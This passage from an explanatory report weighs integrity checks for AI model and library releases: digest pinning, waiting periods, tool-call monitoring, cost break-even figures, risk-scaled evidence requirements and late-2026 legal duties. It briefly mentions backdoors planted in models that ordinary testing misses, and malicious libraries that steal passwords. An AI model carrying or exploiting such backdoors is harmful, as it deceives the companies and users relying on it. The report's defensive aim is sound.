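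A company shouldn't approve a file just because the right publisher signed it. It can pin the version it has examined and wait before using new ones. The two malicious LiteLLM packages were each on PyPI for less than two hours, so a rule that a release must be a day old before it enters a build would have kept both out. The same rule wouldn't have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which was in released versions for about five weeks in 2024 before an engineer noticed it. A waiting period also delays security fixes, so it needs an exception for them.

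### Harm that comes before a response

The claim about early harm is well supported for anything that contains code. A malicious pickle runs as soon as a program loads it, and LiteLLM 1.82.8 ran its malware whenever Python started. Shutting down the server an hour later doesn't recover passwords that were already stolen. The company can replace them, but it may never learn what the thief copied in the meantime.

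The claim is weaker for files that hold only data. Loading the GGUF weights doesn't steal anything, and a bad model does harm through its answers and tool calls. The company can check a tool call before it runs, as Hu and colleagues recommend, for instance by allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm a large refund. This monitoring acts before the harm, so the premise is true only of monitoring that reviews logs afterwards.

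Checking tool calls doesn't help against a malicious library, because the library runs inside the server program and can send passwords out without making a tool call. Blocking a release is therefore most valuable for libraries, loading scripts, skills and model formats that can run code. A wrong passage in the product index is less urgent. If the assistant wrongly quotes a 90-day returns window for an afternoon, the company can fix the text and accept some late returns.

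### Missing history and suppliers who refuse

An article for manufacturers on the legal site Mondaq gives the example of a factory whose AI inspection system starts missing product defects after a vendor update. The cause could be corrupted training data, a tampered model, a faulty library or ordinary changes in the products. Without a record of the model, data and updates, the factory may be unable to identify the cause or show who is responsible.

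Some of this history may be impossible to recover. Liu and Tsai could not recreate a calibration file, but they could recover the quantisation recipe, so an incomplete record doesn't always prevent an investigation. Both results come from a few models.

The practical objection is that suppliers may refuse to provide the records. A gate that required full details of the training data would reject many of the most widely used commercial models. The Mondaq article suggests that a supplier who refuses could instead place the records in escrow with an independent party, to be released under agreed conditions. The supplier could also let an outside security firm review them, or disclose more under a stricter confidentiality agreement. The article warns that a supplier's own statement may not be good enough evidence in a serious lawsuit or a forensic investigation.

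When none of this works, the rule can accept "withheld" as an answer and require other safeguards, such as more testing or fewer permissions. How much testing makes up for a missing history is a matter of judgement. No amount of ordinary testing would have revealed the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted.

### What the checks cost

Computing digests during a download adds almost no time, as Kliukovkin's timings showed. Staff work takes more time, because people have to review templates, investigate false alarms and approve exceptions. Measurements of this staff time are hard to find, as are reliable figures for how often a company should expect an attack.

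A company can at least work out what it would have to believe. With invented numbers:

```
yearly cost of the gate                     60,000 euros
loss from one serious incident              2,000,000 euros
share of incidents the gate prevents        half

break-even    60,000 / (0.5 x 2,000,000)  =  0.06 incidents a year
```

The gate pays for itself if the company would otherwise expect more than one such incident about every 17 years. For an internal tool where an incident would cost 50,000 euros, the same gate would have to prevent 2.4 incidents a year to break even. Checks can therefore cost less than the losses they prevent for one system but not for another in the same company.

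Checks can also turn into paperwork, and the risk is greatest when people write the evidence and nobody checks it. The US government's budget office, OMB, withdrew a federal software rule in January 2026. Its memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), criticizes the rule for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The memorandum gives no data for this, but the complaint is plausible for the kind of evidence it concerned, a form in which a producer declares that it follows secure practices. A producer can sign such a form without changing anything. The complaint applies less to a program that compares two digests and prevents the server from starting if they differ.

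A gate can do more harm than good, most clearly when it delays an urgent fix. A narrow exception like the one for release 20 solves most of this problem, provided that someone authorized to approve it is available at any hour. If the delay is still too long, taking the assistant offline is usually better than releasing a replacement that nobody has identified.

### One strict rule or requirements scaled to risk

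A company could require the same complete set of evidence for every AI release. This rule is simple to explain, and no team can avoid the checks by describing its system as harmless. But it can require weeks of work for a tool that three people use, and when most teams need exceptions, an exception no longer marks an unusual case.

Governments mostly favour scaling requirements to risk. OMB tells each federal agency to choose assurance measures that match its own risks and needs, and says no single method suits everyone. The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, a legal article, proposes criteria for adjusting those duties further according to how severe and uncertain a risk is.

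Engineers who work on integrity checks tend to propose stricter rules than governments do. Kliukovkin's design blocks a model on any verification error, and Koch requires evidence to match the exact artefact, without exception. These positions are fairly easy to reconcile with government policies, because the strict proposals concern checks that a program can do in seconds, while the policies also cover documents and assessments that take people much longer.

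Scaling the evidence requirement to a system's risk has weaknesses. The team that wants to release the system often decides how risky it is, and the risk can change when someone adds a tool. A system's purpose can also be a misleading guide to its risk. An internal chatbot that only searches the staff handbook may run on a machine that holds the passwords for other systems, and a malicious library could steal them as easily there as from a system that looks riskier.

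A reasonable compromise is to keep the cheap checks, and all checks on code, the same for every release and to scale the rest:

| Evidence | Internal handbook search | Assistant that only answers customers | Assistant that issues refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digests match the approved release | Required | Required | Required |
| Pinned libraries, and no model files that can run code | Required | Required | Required |
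| Tests of the exact release | Short suite | Full suite | Full suite, with attempts to exceed the refund limit |
| Review of prompts, templates and tool definitions | One person | One person | Two people |
| Origin of the quantised model | Recorded, with gaps allowed | Recorded, with gaps allowed | Re-derived, or quantised in-house |

The first two rows follow fairly directly from the evidence on early harm and from how little work hashing takes. The other rows are a judgement about how much damage each system could do, and another company might reasonably draw the lines elsewhere.

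### What the law requires in late 2026

A law can require a company to keep a record without holding back any release. As of late 2026, most of the binding rules that bear on this evidence either work that way or don't apply yet:

| Rule | What it requires | Status | Can it hold back a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and protection against attacks such as poisoning | Binding, but postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, before a system enters the market or service |
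| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An SBOM for products with digital elements | Binding from December 2027 | Yes, a product that doesn't comply can't go on sale |
| US medical device law | An SBOM in the application for approval | Binding since March 2023 | Yes, the regulator may refuse the application |
| US connected vehicle rule | Records of supply chain checks, which may include an SBOM | Binding since March 2025 | Not for lack of an SBOM |
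| US federal software policy | An inventory at each agency, with SBOMs optional | Inventory binding on agencies | Only if an agency chooses to |
| G7 minimum elements for AI | A suggested list of fields | Voluntary | No |

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a law postponing them took effect on July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education. For AI built into products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in an annex to the Act, the date is August 2, 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* adds that the change doesn't suspend duties that already applied, including those on makers of general-purpose models.

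Providers of high-risk systems must prepare technical documentation before a system goes on the market or into service. Friedman and Leiserson note that the documentation must describe the system's software components, training data and testing, but that the Act doesn't require an AI-BOM. The amending text the European Union published in July lets smaller companies use a simplified form. It also lets providers scale their quality management to their size, as long as the level of protection stays high enough.

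According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Act's cybersecurity duty requires a high-risk system to resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider's measures must suit the risk and, where appropriate, protect against data and model poisoning. Signatures and digest checks could meet part of this duty, but the Act doesn't require the provider to compare digests at each promotion.

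The support assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, so none of these duties would cover it. They would cover a tool for screening job applicants, even if a company built it from the same 3.5 GB file. The tool's provider would need a written agreement with the model's supplier on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The amended Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from this duty, unless the component is a general-purpose model. On a plain reading, the provider might need such an agreement with a volunteer who publishes quantised models on Hugging Face. Quantising the model in-house would remove one supplier from the chain.

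Under the Act, if a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to hand over documentation and give technical help. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system should not be changed into a high-risk one.

From December 2027, the EU Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of products with digital elements to draw up a machine-readable SBOM covering at least the components the product uses directly. They must show it to the authorities on request but don't have to publish it. This minimum is narrower than CISA's July 2026 list, and an SBOM that met only the minimum could omit LiteLLM if the product used it only through another library. An assistant that runs on the company's own website would probably fall outside this law, unless it were part of a product the company sells.

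US federal agencies used to have to obtain a producer's statement about its development practices before they deployed its software. OMB ended that requirement on January 23, 2026 (Mayer Brown, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and they may include a contract clause that lets them request an SBOM. For cloud services, OMB says the clause should specify the environment that runs in production.

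Medical devices are an exception. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes a binding rule for devices whose software could expose them to cyberattacks. Manufacturers must include an SBOM in their application to the Food and Drug Administration, which may refuse to accept the application if the SBOM is deficient. Of the US rules here, this is the closest to a promotion gate, although it covers only the application and doesn't require a file comparison each time a hospital installs an update.

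The Commerce Department first proposed a connected vehicle rule that would have made carmakers and importers file a bill of materials every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department instead required them to declare that they had checked their supply chains and to provide records on request. The government therefore relies on each company's declaration until it asks to see the records.

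Voluntary guidance can still become an obligation for a company. Morgan Lewis expects the G7 list to appear in contracts, procurement rules and insurance questionnaires. If a large customer makes an AI-BOM a condition of its contract, the support assistant's owner will have to produce one, even if no law requires it.
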